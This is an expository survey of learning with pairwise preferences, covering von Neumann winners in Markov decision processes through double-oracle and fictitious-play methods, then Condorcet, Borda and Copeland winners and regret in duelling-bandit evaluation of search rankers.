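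Busa-Fekete and colleagues suspect that a search doesn't need such reliable rankings, because a later generation can correct a poor choice. They propose lowering the required confidence and using the saved histories to run more generations. They do not report how often the learned policies beat one another or the constant doses, so the experiment doesn't show whether the search found a Condorcet winner, even among the policies it tried.

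## A car race and a quiz show: computing a mixed winner

The minimax theorem guarantees an unbeaten lottery over any finite list of policies, but the search in the cancer experiment had no way to find one. Linear programming can find one when the list is short, using one unknown for each policy's weight and one constraint for each rival that the lottery must not lose to. In decision processes, the list is rarely short. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies (those with a fixed action for each state), too many to write out a table of their margins.

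*Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) shows how to avoid this problem when the probabilities of the process are known. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the kind of decision process described at the start.) A year later, Gilbert and colleagues extended the approach to a learner who doesn't know the probabilities. Both methods avoid building the table by using the fact that finding the best reply to one fixed opponent is an ordinary reward problem, which standard methods solve without listing the policies.

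### One formula for several criteria

Both methods work for all of Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utilities, which compare policies by the average advantage $\varphi$ of one's histories over the other's. The choice of $\varphi$ decides the criterion:

| Criterion | $\varphi(x, y)$ |
|---|---|
| Expected reward | $r(x) - r(y)$ |
| Chance of reaching a threshold $\tau$ | $1$ if only $x$ reaches $\tau$, $-1$ if only $y$ does, otherwise $0$ |
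| Probabilistic dominance | $1$ if $x$ is better, $-1$ if $y$ is better, otherwise $0$ |
| A risk-averse rule for sums of money | $(x - y)/(x + y + 1)^{2/3}$ |

For the threshold criterion, the average of $\varphi$ is A's chance of reaching $\tau$ minus B's chance. For expected reward, the average is also a difference between two scores, one for each policy. These two criteria therefore can't produce a cycle, and some deterministic policy is always best. Probabilistic dominance can't be written as a difference between scores, and neither can the risk-averse rule. Under the risk-averse rule, a lead of €1,000 counts about seven times as much when the opponent has nothing as when the opponent has €9,000.

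### Paying each outcome its margin

Suppose that the opponent's policy is fixed and that its runs end in final state $g$ with probability $q(g)$. If our own runs end in final state $f$ with probability $p(f)$, then our margin is

$$\varphi(p,q) = \sum_f p(f)\,R_q(f), \qquad R_q(f) = \sum_g q(g)\,\varphi(f,g).$$

$R_q(f)$ is the margin of outcome $f$ over the opponent's outcomes. It doesn't depend on our policy, so we can treat it as a reward for ending in $f$. Our policy's margin over the opponent is then its expected reward. Dynamic programming finds a policy that maximises this reward by working backwards from the final states, and at least one best reply is always deterministic.

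Gilbert (2017), in *Oracle-based Algorithms for Optimizing Sophisticated Decision Criteria*, works through the reply to die A in the dice game. A shows 1 with probability 1/6 and 4 with probability 5/6, so the rewards for the six numbers are

$$-\tfrac56,\quad -\tfrac46,\quad -\tfrac46,\quad \tfrac16,\quad 1,\quad 1.$$

A player who has declined A can throw B, which is worth $\tfrac56 \times (-\tfrac46) + \tfrac16 \times 1 = -\tfrac7{18}$, or C, which is worth $\tfrac12 \times (-\tfrac46) + \tfrac12 \times 1 = \tfrac16$. C is better, so declining A is worth 1/6. Throwing A is worth 0, because any policy is worth 0 against itself, so the best reply is to decline A and throw C.

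These rewards come from the comparisons, so no designer had to invent them. They change with the opponent; for example, a 4 is worth 1/6 against die A but 2/3 against die B.

The final state has to record everything that affects the judge's preferences. Gilbert gives an example in which a player receives 2 or 5 points with equal chance and then picks one of two gambles. The first pays 7 with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise, and the second pays 9 or nothing with equal chance. The player wants a total of at least 11. Always taking the first gamble succeeds 30% of the time, and always taking the second succeeds 50%. Taking the first with 5 points and the second with 2 succeeds 55% of the time, but a policy can do this only if the state includes the running total.

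Adding the total increases the number of states by an amount that depends on the problem. In Gilbert's tests on simple grids, a few hundred states became thousands or tens of thousands, and the computation took between a few seconds and half an hour. A version of the cancer problem grew only from 5,078 states to 5,129 and took about two minutes.

### Building a short list of policies

The 2015 method starts with one arbitrary policy and adds others only when they are needed:

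1. Find the unbeaten lottery over the policies on the list, by linear programming.
2. Find the best reply to that lottery among all policies, by dynamic programming.
3. If the reply has a positive margin over the lottery, add it to the list and repeat. Otherwise stop.

The stopping test is conclusive because if the best reply can't beat the lottery, no policy can. The process must end because every reply that beats the lottery is new to the list, and there are finitely many deterministic policies. McMahan and co-authors introduced this algorithm in 2003 as the "double oracle", named after its two best-reply routines, one for each player. Here the game is symmetric, so one routine is enough.

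In the dice example, the method starts with B. The best reply is A, with a margin of 14/36. On the list {A, B}, the unbeaten lottery is A alone, and the best reply to it is C, with a margin of 6/36. With all three dice on the list, the method finds the winning lottery, which no reply beats, and stops. The method saves no work with only three dice, but it does in larger problems. On one model of a quiz show, which has 496 states after adding the running total, it needed eight rounds and nine seconds.

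The number of rounds has no such guarantee, and a winner that mixes many policies needs a long list. Gilbert also gives a single linear program that avoids lists. It minimises the value of the best reply, and its unknowns are that value and the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step. Its size depends on the number of states rather than the number of policies. When all rewards are whole numbers, its solving time grows polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps and the size of the largest reward. The double-oracle method can still be faster. On decision trees of height 12, a similar linear program took 54 seconds on average, and the double-oracle method took 0.16.

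Allowing lotteries guarantees that the problem has a solution and also makes it easier to solve. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017) prove in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* that finding the best deterministic plan in a decision tree is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless a large class of problems thought to be hard can also be solved efficiently. Finding the best randomised plan takes only polynomial time.

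### Drawing once per run or at every step

The double oracle returns a mixed policy, while the linear program returns a randomised one, with a fresh draw in each state. In the dice game the two were equally good, and there is a general recipe for converting the first kind into the second. Suppose the lottery picks policy $\pi_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$. Then, in state $s$ at step $t$, the randomised policy should take action $a$ with probability

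$$\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\, P(\pi_i \text{ is in } s \text{ at step } t \text{ and takes } a)}{\sum_i \alpha_i\, P(\pi_i \text{ is in } s \text{ at step } t)}.$$

In words, the probability of taking $a$ is the proportion of the lottery's runs in $s$ at that step that take $a$. This proportion depends on how likely each policy is to reach $s$ at that step, so it usually differs from the weights in the lottery. In the dice game, the lottery throws B with probability 3/13, but only the 10/13 of runs that decline A reach the later choice, so B has probability 3/10 there.

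The two policies then visit each state equally often at each step and end in each final state equally often, but they can produce different histories. Suppose someone eats out on two evenings, and a coin toss on the first evening picks one of two restaurants for both. Tossing a separate coin each evening sends them to each restaurant equally often on each evening, but half the time they visit both, which never happens with the single toss. If the judge cares about variety, the two policies are equivalent only when the state on the second evening includes the first evening's choice, because the recipe then sends the diner back to the same restaurant.

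### The quiz show

Gilbert's main example is the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, with models that Perea and Puerto fitted to the 2003 Spanish version. A contestant faces up to 15 questions of increasing difficulty for increasing sums. They can walk away with their winnings before any question, but a wrong answer reduces their winnings to the amount secured at question 5 or 10, or to nothing if they have secured neither. They can use each of three lifelines once: removing two wrong answers, phoning a friend and asking the audience. In the simpler model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the question and the lifelines used on it.

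The policy with the highest expected winnings uses its lifelines on questions 9, 10 and 12, and walks away with €36,000 before question 13 if it gets that far. It often fails to get that far, and its average winnings are €2,387.

The von Neumann winner under probabilistic dominance is a lottery over three much more cautious policies. All of them answer the first three questions unaided, remove two answers at question 4 and phone a friend at question 5, where the winnings become secure. They differ in when they ask the audience:

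| Weight | Asks the audience at | Walks away with |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | question 5 | €2,700 |
| 7% | question 7 | €2,700 |
| 39% | question 8 | €3,600 |

The equivalent randomised policy asks the audience at question 5 with probability 0.54. If that lifeline is still available at question 7, the policy uses it there with probability 7/(7 + 39), or about 0.15, and otherwise keeps it for question 8.

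This lottery wins more money than the policy with the highest average winnings in 44% of comparisons and at least as much in 75%. It therefore loses in 25%, for a margin of 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19. In a more detailed model, where the contestant can tell how many of the four answers might be right, the figures are 48% and 70%, for a margin of 0.18. The policy that maximises expected winnings averages €1,717 in that model, again more than the lottery.

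These large margins arise because, as with the safe and risky policies, the lottery trades a small chance of a very large prize for a better chance of a modest one.

### Playing against one's own past

The double oracle requires the probabilities of the process. When these are unknown, Gilbert and colleagues use fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, a player chooses the best reply to the mixture of everything played so far. In a symmetric game, a single player can do this against their own past choices.

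They trace the opening rounds of the dice game, starting with B, and the same arithmetic gives the later ones. The table shows each point at which the best reply changes:

| Rounds so far | A | B | C | Best reply | Its margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A | 0.389 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | C | 0.100 |
| 18 | 4 | 1 | 13 | B | 0.034 |
| 25 | 4 | 8 | 13 | A | 0.038 |
| 35 | 14 | 8 | 13 | C | 0.029 |
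| 61 | 14 | 8 | 39 | B | 0.017 |

The player throws A until it is so common in the record that C becomes the better reply, then throws C until B becomes the better reply, and so on in ever longer streaks. After 61 rounds the shares are 23%, 13% and 64%, compared with 23%, 23% and 54% in the winning lottery.

The last column is what Gilbert and colleagues call the loss, the largest margin that any policy has over the record. It is zero exactly when the record is unbeaten. To see why it shrinks, let the record $p$ move smoothly towards its best reply $b$, at a rate $b - p$. The loss is $L = \varphi(b,p)$. A small change in the best reply itself has no effect on $L$, because $b$ already maximises it, so only the movement of $p$ matters:

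$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \varphi(b,\, b - p) = \varphi(b,b) - \varphi(b,p) = -L.$$

The loss therefore decays like $e^{-t}$. Since the $n$th round changes the record by a fraction $1/n$, $t$ grows like $\log n$, and the loss would be proportional to $1/n$. Real fictitious play moves in jumps and is slower. Its loss after 61 rounds is 0.017, whereas the $1/n$ rate would give 0.006. Gilbert calls the method very slow in general, and cites a 2010 theorem that in some games it takes exponentially many rounds to first play an action in the solution.

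It needs very little memory because the rewards $R_q(f)$ depend only on how often each final state has occurred. A player can forget the policies and store one frequency for each final state, which means six numbers in the dice game.

The player doesn't observe a policy's full distribution either, only the outcome of each run. Suppose the first run uses B and gives 3. The record is then "always 3", and the best reply is A. If the next two runs use A and give 4 and then 1, the record is one third each of 1, 3 and 4. A appears to have a margin of 4/9 against this record, but its margin over the policies actually played (A twice and B once) is 7/54, less than a third as much. Gilbert and colleagues prove that such errors average out and the loss still tends to zero.

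### Two speeds of learning

Someone who doesn't know the probabilities has to learn a best reply instead of computing it. Gilbert and colleagues use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the next state.

Q-learning needs fixed rewards, but here the rewards change whenever the record does. The solution, from a 1997 paper by Vivek Borkar, is to update the record and Q-learning's estimates all the time, at different speeds. The alternative is to repeatedly freeze the record until Q-learning settles, but nobody knows in advance how long that takes. After $k$ updates, the step size is $1/(k+1)$ for the record and, in the experiments, $1/(k+1)^{11/20}$ for an estimate. When both have had a million updates,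 the estimate's step size is about 500 times the record's, so the rewards hardly change while the estimates adjust.

The difference shows early on. Suppose after 50 throws the record has equal shares of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the learner estimates the value of throwing B at 0.3. It throws B and gets a 3. This beats a fifth of the record and loses to three fifths, so the reward is −0.4. With the slightly different step size of the paper's worked example, the estimate for B falls from 0.3 to about 0.2, while the share of 3s in the record rises only from 20% to 21.6%.

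They call the combined method SSB Q-learning and prove that the loss of its record tends to zero with probability 1, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state. This guarantee applies to the record of the whole run. At any given moment the learner is following a single deterministic policy, so keeping only the latest policy would lose the guarantee. In the dice game, for example, that policy is always one die, which another die beats. A possible remedy, based on the conversion recipe, is to count how often the learner has taken each action in each state at each step and use the proportions as a randomised policy.

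#### What exploration costs

To keep trying everything, the learner plays each run at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and leaves the outcomes of these random runs out of the record. They still count in the learner's actual results, which in the long run are a mixture of the winning distribution, with weight $1 - \varepsilon$, and random play, with weight $\varepsilon$. A rival's margin is at most 0 against the winning distribution and at most 1 against random play, so its margin over the mixture is at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, no rival wins more than 55% of the time, counting ties as half.

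The actual loss is usually smaller, because random play is seldom as bad as losing every time. In the dice game, a learner that chooses at random throws A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. The best reply to that is A, which wins by a margin of 2/36. The learner therefore loses a tenth of this, or about 0.006, by exploring.

### Dice, a grid and a race

Gilbert and colleagues tested the method with probabilistic dominance for ten million steps on each of four problems: the dice game, the simpler quiz show, a small grid and a car race. The loss of the record fell towards zero in all four, and the loss of the actual results ended far below the limit of 0.1. In the dice game, the shares of A, B and C traced shrinking triangles around the winning lottery, much as in the table of rounds, though exploration shifted the triangles slightly.

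The grid tests the case of a judge whose preferences are circular. It has nine cells, and the player starts in the bottom right corner. The player can move only up or left, and each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.2. Each run ends in one of the other three corners, which beat one another like rock, paper and scissors. The solution can be worked out by hand. A player who reaches each corner a third of the time ties with every rival. They do this by aiming up or left with equal chance on the first move, then aiming to continue in the direction they just moved with probability 7/9. Allowing for mistakes, they continue straight two thirds of the time and reach one of the nearer corners. Otherwise they turn inwards and end in the far corner. No deterministic policy achieves this, because it reaches each nearer corner with probability 0.04, 0.16 or 0.64.

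In the race, a car has to pass six positions on a track at slow, medium or fast speed. At each step the driver can accelerate, brake or hold the speed, and the faster the car, the more likely it is to run off the track and be eliminated. Any finish is better than elimination, and a faster finish is better than a slower one. An ordinary Q-learner needs a number for elimination, so Gilbert and colleagues trained three of them, with penalties of 10, 25 and 40, where each unit of time costs 1. The results are averages over 20 training runs:

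| Driver | Eliminated | Average time when finishing | SSB Q-learning wins | Wins or ties | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB Q-learning | 41% | 5.29 | – | – | – |
| Penalty 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 37% | 64% | 0.01 |
| Penalty 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 48% | 66% | 0.14 |
| Penalty 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 54% | 66% | 0.20 |

The margins are calculated from the two columns before them. Against the driver with penalty 10, SSB Q-learning wins 37% of races and loses 100 − 64 = 36%, so it leads by 1 percentage point. The published figures are rounded to the nearest point, and rounding alone means the true margin could be anywhere from 0 to 2 points. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that their driver is more likely to produce the better result against all three drivers. This is clear for the penalties of 25 and 40, but not for 10.

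The SSB driver beats different opponents in different ways. If the two cars race independently, the SSB driver finishes and the driver with penalty 10 is eliminated in about 28% of races. These races account for most of the SSB driver's wins against that opponent. When both finish, the SSB driver wins only about 28% of the time and loses about 48%. Against the cautious driver with penalty 40, it wins nearly nine in ten of the races that both finish.

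A small margin over one opponent doesn't mean that the method failed, because a von Neumann winner ties with every policy in its own mixture. If a penalty of 10 happened to produce a policy close to one of those, the margin would be close to zero. Gilbert and colleagues don't report what the mixture for the race contained, so readers can't check this. The comparison does show that a well-chosen penalty can do practically as well as the new method, but choosing one is difficult. A designer who settled on 40 would have lost by 0.20, and the order of the outcomes gives no reason to prefer 10 to 40.

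## Search-engine rankers: how often a winner exists in data

The three dice show that a Condorcet winner may not exist. Web search provides some evidence of how often that happens. A ranker is a function that sorts documents by how relevant they seem to a query, and a search company may have dozens to choose from. Researchers have taken one set of 64 rankers and another of 136, estimated how often each ranker beats each of the others in its set, and worked out how many smaller sets drawn from them have a Condorcet winner.

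### From clicks to win probabilities

Users seldom grade search results, but an engineer can use their clicks to compare two rankers. The engineer interleaves the rankers' results, merging the two lists into one, and shows the merged list to a user. The engineer can then infer from the clicks which ranker did better, for instance by counting how many of the clicked documents each one contributed. Repeating this over many queries gives an estimate of the probability that one ranker beats the other.

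Here, a ranker is a policy and a search is a run. Two rankers being compared answer the same query for the same user, so the same chance events affect both, as in the shared-roll example. The limits on cycles therefore don't apply, because they assume independent runs.

The published estimates come from simulated users. The datasets, LETOR NP2004 and MSLR, contain queries, documents and human judgements of relevance. Each ranker sorts the documents by a single feature, such as PageRank, a score that depends on the links between web pages. A click model then turns the relevance judgements into random clicks. Researchers use three such models:

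- a perfect user examines every document in the list;
- a navigational user is looking for one particular page;
- an informational user wants to learn about several sides of a topic, and tends to read on even after finding a highly relevant document.

*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) uses 4,000 simulated comparisons for each of the 2,016 pairs among 64 LETOR rankers, so the standard error of each estimated probability is at most 0.008. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* uses 400,000 comparisons for each of the 9,180 pairs among 136 MSLR rankers, which lowers that limit to 0.0008.

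### What early methods assumed

Comparing every pair of rankers thousands of times with real users would mean showing many people results from bad rankers. The duelling bandit problem models this difficulty. In each round, a learner picks two of $K$ options and sees only which one wins. Option $i$ beats option $j$ with a fixed probability $p_{ij}$, which the learner doesn't know. The aim is to find the best option while rarely picking poor ones.

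Early methods needed these probabilities to be very consistent. As Zoghi and colleagues (2014) explain in the conference version of their paper, the method of Yue and co-authors (2012) requires a total order, in which every option beats all those below it, and two further conditions. Strong stochastic transitivity requires, for any options $i$, $j$ and $k$ in order from best to worst, that

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}).$$

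So the best of the three must beat the worst at least as often as either of them wins or loses against the one in the middle. The stochastic triangle inequality limits how large the first option's lead over the last can be:

$$p_{ik} - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \left(p_{ij} - \tfrac12\right) + \left(p_{jk} - \tfrac12\right).$$

For three rankers, three probabilities determine the whole matrix:

| Matrix | 1 beats 2 | 2 beats 3 | 1 beats 3 |
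|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 60% | 60% | 65% |
| Inconsistent | 60% | 90% | 55% |

The first matrix meets both conditions, because 65% is more than 60% and a 15-point lead is less than 10 + 10 points. In the second, ranker 1 is still the strict Condorcet winner, but strong stochastic transitivity would require it to beat ranker 3 at least 90% of the time.

A later method by Yue and Joachims, Beat the Mean, tolerates such violations up to a factor $\gamma$, which must satisfy

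$$\gamma\left(p_{1k} - \tfrac12\right) \ge \max\left(p_{1j} - \tfrac12,\; p_{jk} - \tfrac12\right),$$

where option 1 is the best. (The appendix by Zoghi and colleagues omits the halves, but then $\gamma$ would never need to exceed 2, and their own values are far larger.) The inconsistent matrix needs $\gamma = 0.4/0.05 = 8$. The method's performance guarantee contains $\gamma^7$, which is about two million for this matrix. For the sets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers in their experiments, Zoghi and colleagues report values of 4.85, 11.6 and 47.3. The last of these, raised to the seventh power, is about 500 billion, so the guarantee says practically nothing about real performance.

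### How often a winner exists

Zoghi and colleagues counted how many sets of each size have a Condorcet winner. If ranker $r$ beats $N_r$ of the other 63, it is the winner of every set that contains it and $K-1$ of the rankers it beats. No set has two strict winners, so the share of sets of size $K$ with a winner is

$$P_K = \frac{\sum_r \binom{N_r}{K-1}}{\binom{64}{K}}.$$

(The paper has $K$ in place of $K-1$, which would make $P_{64}$ zero.) The share of sets with a winner was above 97% at every size. If a coin toss had decided each pair, the share would have been only about 2% for sets of ten.

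The share of sets with a total order fell quickly as the sets grew. A total order fails if any three rankers form a cycle, but a Condorcet winner is unaffected by cycles among the rankers it beats. Even rare cycles rule out most total orders. A set of ten contains 120 trios, so if 1% of trios were cycles, it would contain 1.2 cycles on average. A set of three without ties lacks a winner only when it is a cycle, so the 97% figure implies that fewer than 3% of trios are cycles.

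For the MSLR rankers, by contrast, *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) and *Copeland Dueling Bandits* both report that the share of sets of rankers with a winner fell rapidly as the sets grew.

| Study | Rankers | Simulated user | Sets with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoghi and colleagues | 64, LETOR | Navigational | Over 97% at every size |
| Dudík and colleagues | 136, MSLR | Informational | Share drops rapidly with size |
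| *Copeland Dueling Bandits* | 136, MSLR | Informational | Share drops rapidly, and the full set has none |

The last two studies share an author and use the same rankers and the same kind of user, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The studies differ in dataset, number of rankers, click model and precision. Precision is unlikely to explain their different results, because random errors in the estimates tend to create false cycles, yet the study with the larger errors found fewer sets without a winner. The click model can decide whether there is a winner. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* reports that the full set of 136 MSLR rankers has a Condorcet winner under the perfect and navigational click models but not under the informational one, with the same rankers and relevance judgements in all three cases.

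The paper suggests that informational users are more likely to reveal cycles because they look further down the list than navigational users. This can't be the whole explanation, since perfect users examine every document and still produce a winner. Noise may also play a part. If informational users click on more irrelevant documents, the win probabilities move closer to one half, and small effects can then decide which ranker wins a pair. No one has tested the noise explanation on these rankers.

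Even if the full set of rankers has a Condorcet winner, a small subset may not. Dudík and colleagues adapted their experiment from *Relative confidence sampling for efficient on-line ranker evaluation* (2014), which used perfect users, and they cite it as evidence that sets without a winner arise regularly. With perfect users, the full set has a winner, but only 7% of random sets of ten include that ranker. The other 93% have a winner only if one of their own rankers beats the other nine.

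All these figures come from simulated clicks on one family of datasets, and from rankers much simpler than a real search engine. The simulated users share the same relevance judgements, whereas real users can disagree about which documents are relevant. This might produce more cycles, as disagreement does among voters. The figures show that the frequency of winners can be very high or fall rapidly in closely related problems, but they don't give a rate for search engines in general.

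### Borda winners and Condorcet winners

The Borda rule can pass over a Condorcet winner, as it did in the earlier example with five voters. In the inconsistent matrix, the Borda scores are

$$\frac{0.60 + 0.55}{2} = 0.575, \qquad \frac{0.40 + 0.90}{2} = 0.65, \qquad \frac{0.45 + 0.10}{2} = 0.275.$$

Ranker 2 is the Borda winner because it beats ranker 3 so often, even though users prefer ranker 1 to ranker 2 in 60% of comparisons.

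Chen, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Combinatorial Pure Exploration for Dueling Bandits*, give a similar example in which the options are five teams, each with two positions to fill. The Condorcet winner has an average win probability of 61.5% and the Borda winner 64%, counting each team's comparison with itself as a tie. Both teams have the same person in one position. In the other position, the Condorcet winner's candidate beats each alternative 55% of the time. The Borda winner's candidate loses narrowly to the Condorcet winner's but always beats the third candidate.

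Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026) prove in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* that the two rules can't disagree in this way under strong stochastic transitivity. Let $a$ be the Condorcet winner and $i$ any other option. If $i$ beats some third option $j$, transitivity means that $a$ beats $j$ at least as often as $i$ does. If $i$ loses to $j$, $a$ does better than $i$ because it beats $j$. Since $a$ also beats $i$, its average win rate can't be lower than $i$'s.

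Zoghi and colleagues favor the Condorcet winner over the Borda winner because users offered a choice between the two would prefer the Condorcet winner. They argue that how the two fare against other rankers is therefore irrelevant. They add that finding a Borda winner needs no special method. A learner can compare each ranker with random opponents and treat each win as a reward, which is an ordinary bandit problem.

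Akash and colleagues reply that the Borda winner can better reflect the underlying preferences and is less sensitive to errors in the estimates. The inconsistent matrix supports the second point. If ranker 1's estimated chance against ranker 3 were 49% instead of 55%, the three rankers would appear to form a cycle with no Condorcet winner, but ranker 2 would still have the highest Borda score.

But the Borda winner, like the Copeland ranking, can change when someone adds a copy of an existing option. With two extra copies of ranker 1, ranker 1's Borda score is 0.5375 and ranker 2's is 0.525, so ranker 1 now wins under both rules.

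### When there is no Condorcet winner

Dudík and colleagues give a matrix of five options in which the remaining rules disagree as well. Each entry is the margin of the option in that row over the option in that column:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.95 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
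| 5 | 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Every row has a negative entry, so each option loses to at least one other. The rules then choose as follows:

| Option | Rivals beaten (Copeland) | Borda score | Weight in the von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.444 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.538 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.538 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.550 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.431 | 0 |

Option 4 wins under both Copeland and Borda, although option 1 beats it 75% of the time. The von Neumann winner is the even lottery over options 1, 2 and 3, which gives option 4 no weight. This lottery ties with each of those three options, because they form a symmetrical cycle. It beats option 4 by an average margin of (0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2)/3 = 0.033 and option 5 by 0.017. The Smith set contains all five options, so it doesn't narrow the choice.

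Such a complete disagreement between Copeland and von Neumann winners is rare among the rankers. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* reports that, in sets drawn from the 136 MSLR rankers, the von Neumann winner gives weight to at least one Copeland winner in 99.94% of matrices and to every Copeland winner in 94.2%. These percentages include sets with a Condorcet winner, where the two rules must agree, so they overstate the agreement in sets without one.

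The Borda rule agrees much less often. Its winner was also a Copeland winner in 51% of the matrices, so choosing by average performance instead of pairwise victories would have changed the answer about half the time. The Borda winner had some weight in the von Neumann winner in 78% of the matrices. This figure is higher partly because the von Neumann winner is a lottery that can include several options, which makes overlap easier.

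Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million matrices and never needed a lottery over more than five rankers. Fewer than 0.03% of the matrices required five, and the vast majority required one or three. So when there was no single winner, a company could usually have used a lottery over three rankers instead.

### What counts as a mistake

Researchers measure a learner by its regret, which is the total shortfall of the options it chose compared with the best choice. What the best choice is depends on the target. If option 1 is the Condorcet winner, comparing $i$ with $j$ costs

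$$\frac{(p_{1i} - \frac12) + (p_{1j} - \frac12)}{2}.$$

The cost is zero only when the learner compares the winner with itself, which in practice means showing users its results alone. Borda regret instead subtracts the average Borda score of the two chosen options from the highest Borda score. For the inconsistent matrix, the cost per round of using one ranker on both sides is:

| Ranker | Condorcet regret | Borda regret |
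|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.375 |

Choosing ranker 3 incurs less Condorcet regret than choosing ranker 2, even though ranker 2 wins 90% of their comparisons. Condorcet regret depends only on how each ranker does against ranker 1, and ranker 3 loses to ranker 1 by a smaller margin.

Copeland regret works without a Condorcet winner. Divide each option's Copeland score by $K - 1$, double the highest result and subtract the results of the two chosen options. Dudík and colleagues use another measure, the largest average margin that any one rival would have had over the options the learner chose. This is the same as the loss of the record in the fictitious play of Gilbert and colleagues, averaged over rounds. In the five-option example, the measures disagree about which behaviour is free of regret:

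| Choice in every round | Copeland regret | Borda regret | Largest rival margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lottery over options 1, 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.044 | 0 |

An algorithm guaranteed low regret for one target can therefore perform badly on another. When a strict Condorcet winner exists, Dudík and colleagues' measure is equivalent to Condorcet regret up to a constant factor.

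No learner can avoid regret. Distinguishing a win probability of $\frac12 + \Delta$ from an even chance takes a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, and each adds about $\Delta$ of regret, so the regret from ruling out one option is proportional to $1/\Delta$. The learner must also keep checking in case early results were misleading, which adds a factor of $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) shows that the best achievable constant is the same whether the options have a total order or only a Condorcet winner, so assuming a total order does not reduce the best achievable regret in the long run.

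### Learning without assuming a winner

Assuming a Condorcet winner can still do harm. RUCB, the algorithm of Zoghi and colleagues, gives each option the benefit of the doubt. If option $i$ has won $w$ of its $n$ comparisons with $j$ by round $t$, the algorithm uses the optimistic estimate

$$u_{ij} = \frac{w}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the amount of optimism. An option remains a candidate as long as this estimate is at least one half against every rival. The algorithm picks one candidate and compares it with the rival that has the highest optimistic estimate against it. When a winner exists, it is eventually the only candidate left, and the algorithm compares it with itself. In tests on the 64 LETOR rankers and random subsets of them, RUCB had 5 to 10 times less regret than the strongest earlier method they tested.

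When no Condorcet winner exists, RUCB can eliminate every candidate once it has enough evidence, and it then picks one at random. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* tested RUCB on five MSLR rankers chosen to have no Condorcet winner, and RUCB's Copeland regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper's own algorithm, CCB, looks for a Copeland winner. It makes optimistic estimates of how many rivals each option beats, and tests the leading option against rivals that seem likely to beat it. CCB had the lowest regret of the methods in that experiment, and it also did slightly better than RUCB in another example that had a Condorcet winner. This is only one example, but it suggests that an algorithm need not have much higher regret if it doesn't assume a Condorcet winner exists.

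Dudík and colleagues look for the von Neumann winner by having two copies of a learning algorithm play each other. In each round, each copy picks an option, and the copy whose option wins gets a reward of 1 while the other gets −1. If both copies do nearly as well as the best fixed choice, their average behaviour approaches an unbeaten lottery. Total regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, even if an opponent changes the preferences from round to round.

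The options can also be policies that choose a ranker using information about the query and the user. The regret bound then grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies, so going from a thousand policies to a million raises it by about 40%. But this method needs memory and time proportional to the number of policies. For larger problems, Dudík and colleagues give two other algorithms that avoid listing the policies by repeatedly using a standard classification method to find the best policy for given losses. The double oracle avoids listing policies in much the same way.

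More recent work compares several options at once. *Multi-Dueling Bandits and Their Application to Online Ranker Evaluation* (2016) merges search results from several rankers into one list and infers an outcome for every pair of rankers. Akash and colleagues (March 2026) consider a learner that fills $m$ places with options and sees only which place wins. Their user model is equivalent to choosing two places at random and comparing the options in them.

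Their method for the Condorcet target fills all the places with copies of just two options, which reduces the problem to ordinary duels. When $m$ is even and each option fills half the places, the two random places hold different options with probability

$$\beta = \frac{m}{2(m-1)}.$$

When both places hold the same option, the result gives no information about which option is better. With ten places, $\beta$ is 5/9, so an option that wins 60% of duels wins only 55.6% of these comparisons. The method can therefore use any duelling algorithm, but each comparison gives less information with ten places than with two.

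This part of the paper still assumes a Condorcet winner, which must stay the same even if the other preferences change. The part on Borda regret needs no such assumption, because some option always has the highest average win rate. But when preferences can change arbitrarily, Borda regret over $T$ rounds must grow at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$, whereas Condorcet regret can be held to $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants and the number of options, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000 after a million rounds. Borda regret is higher partly because estimating an option's average win rate requires comparing it with all kinds of opponents, including bad ones.

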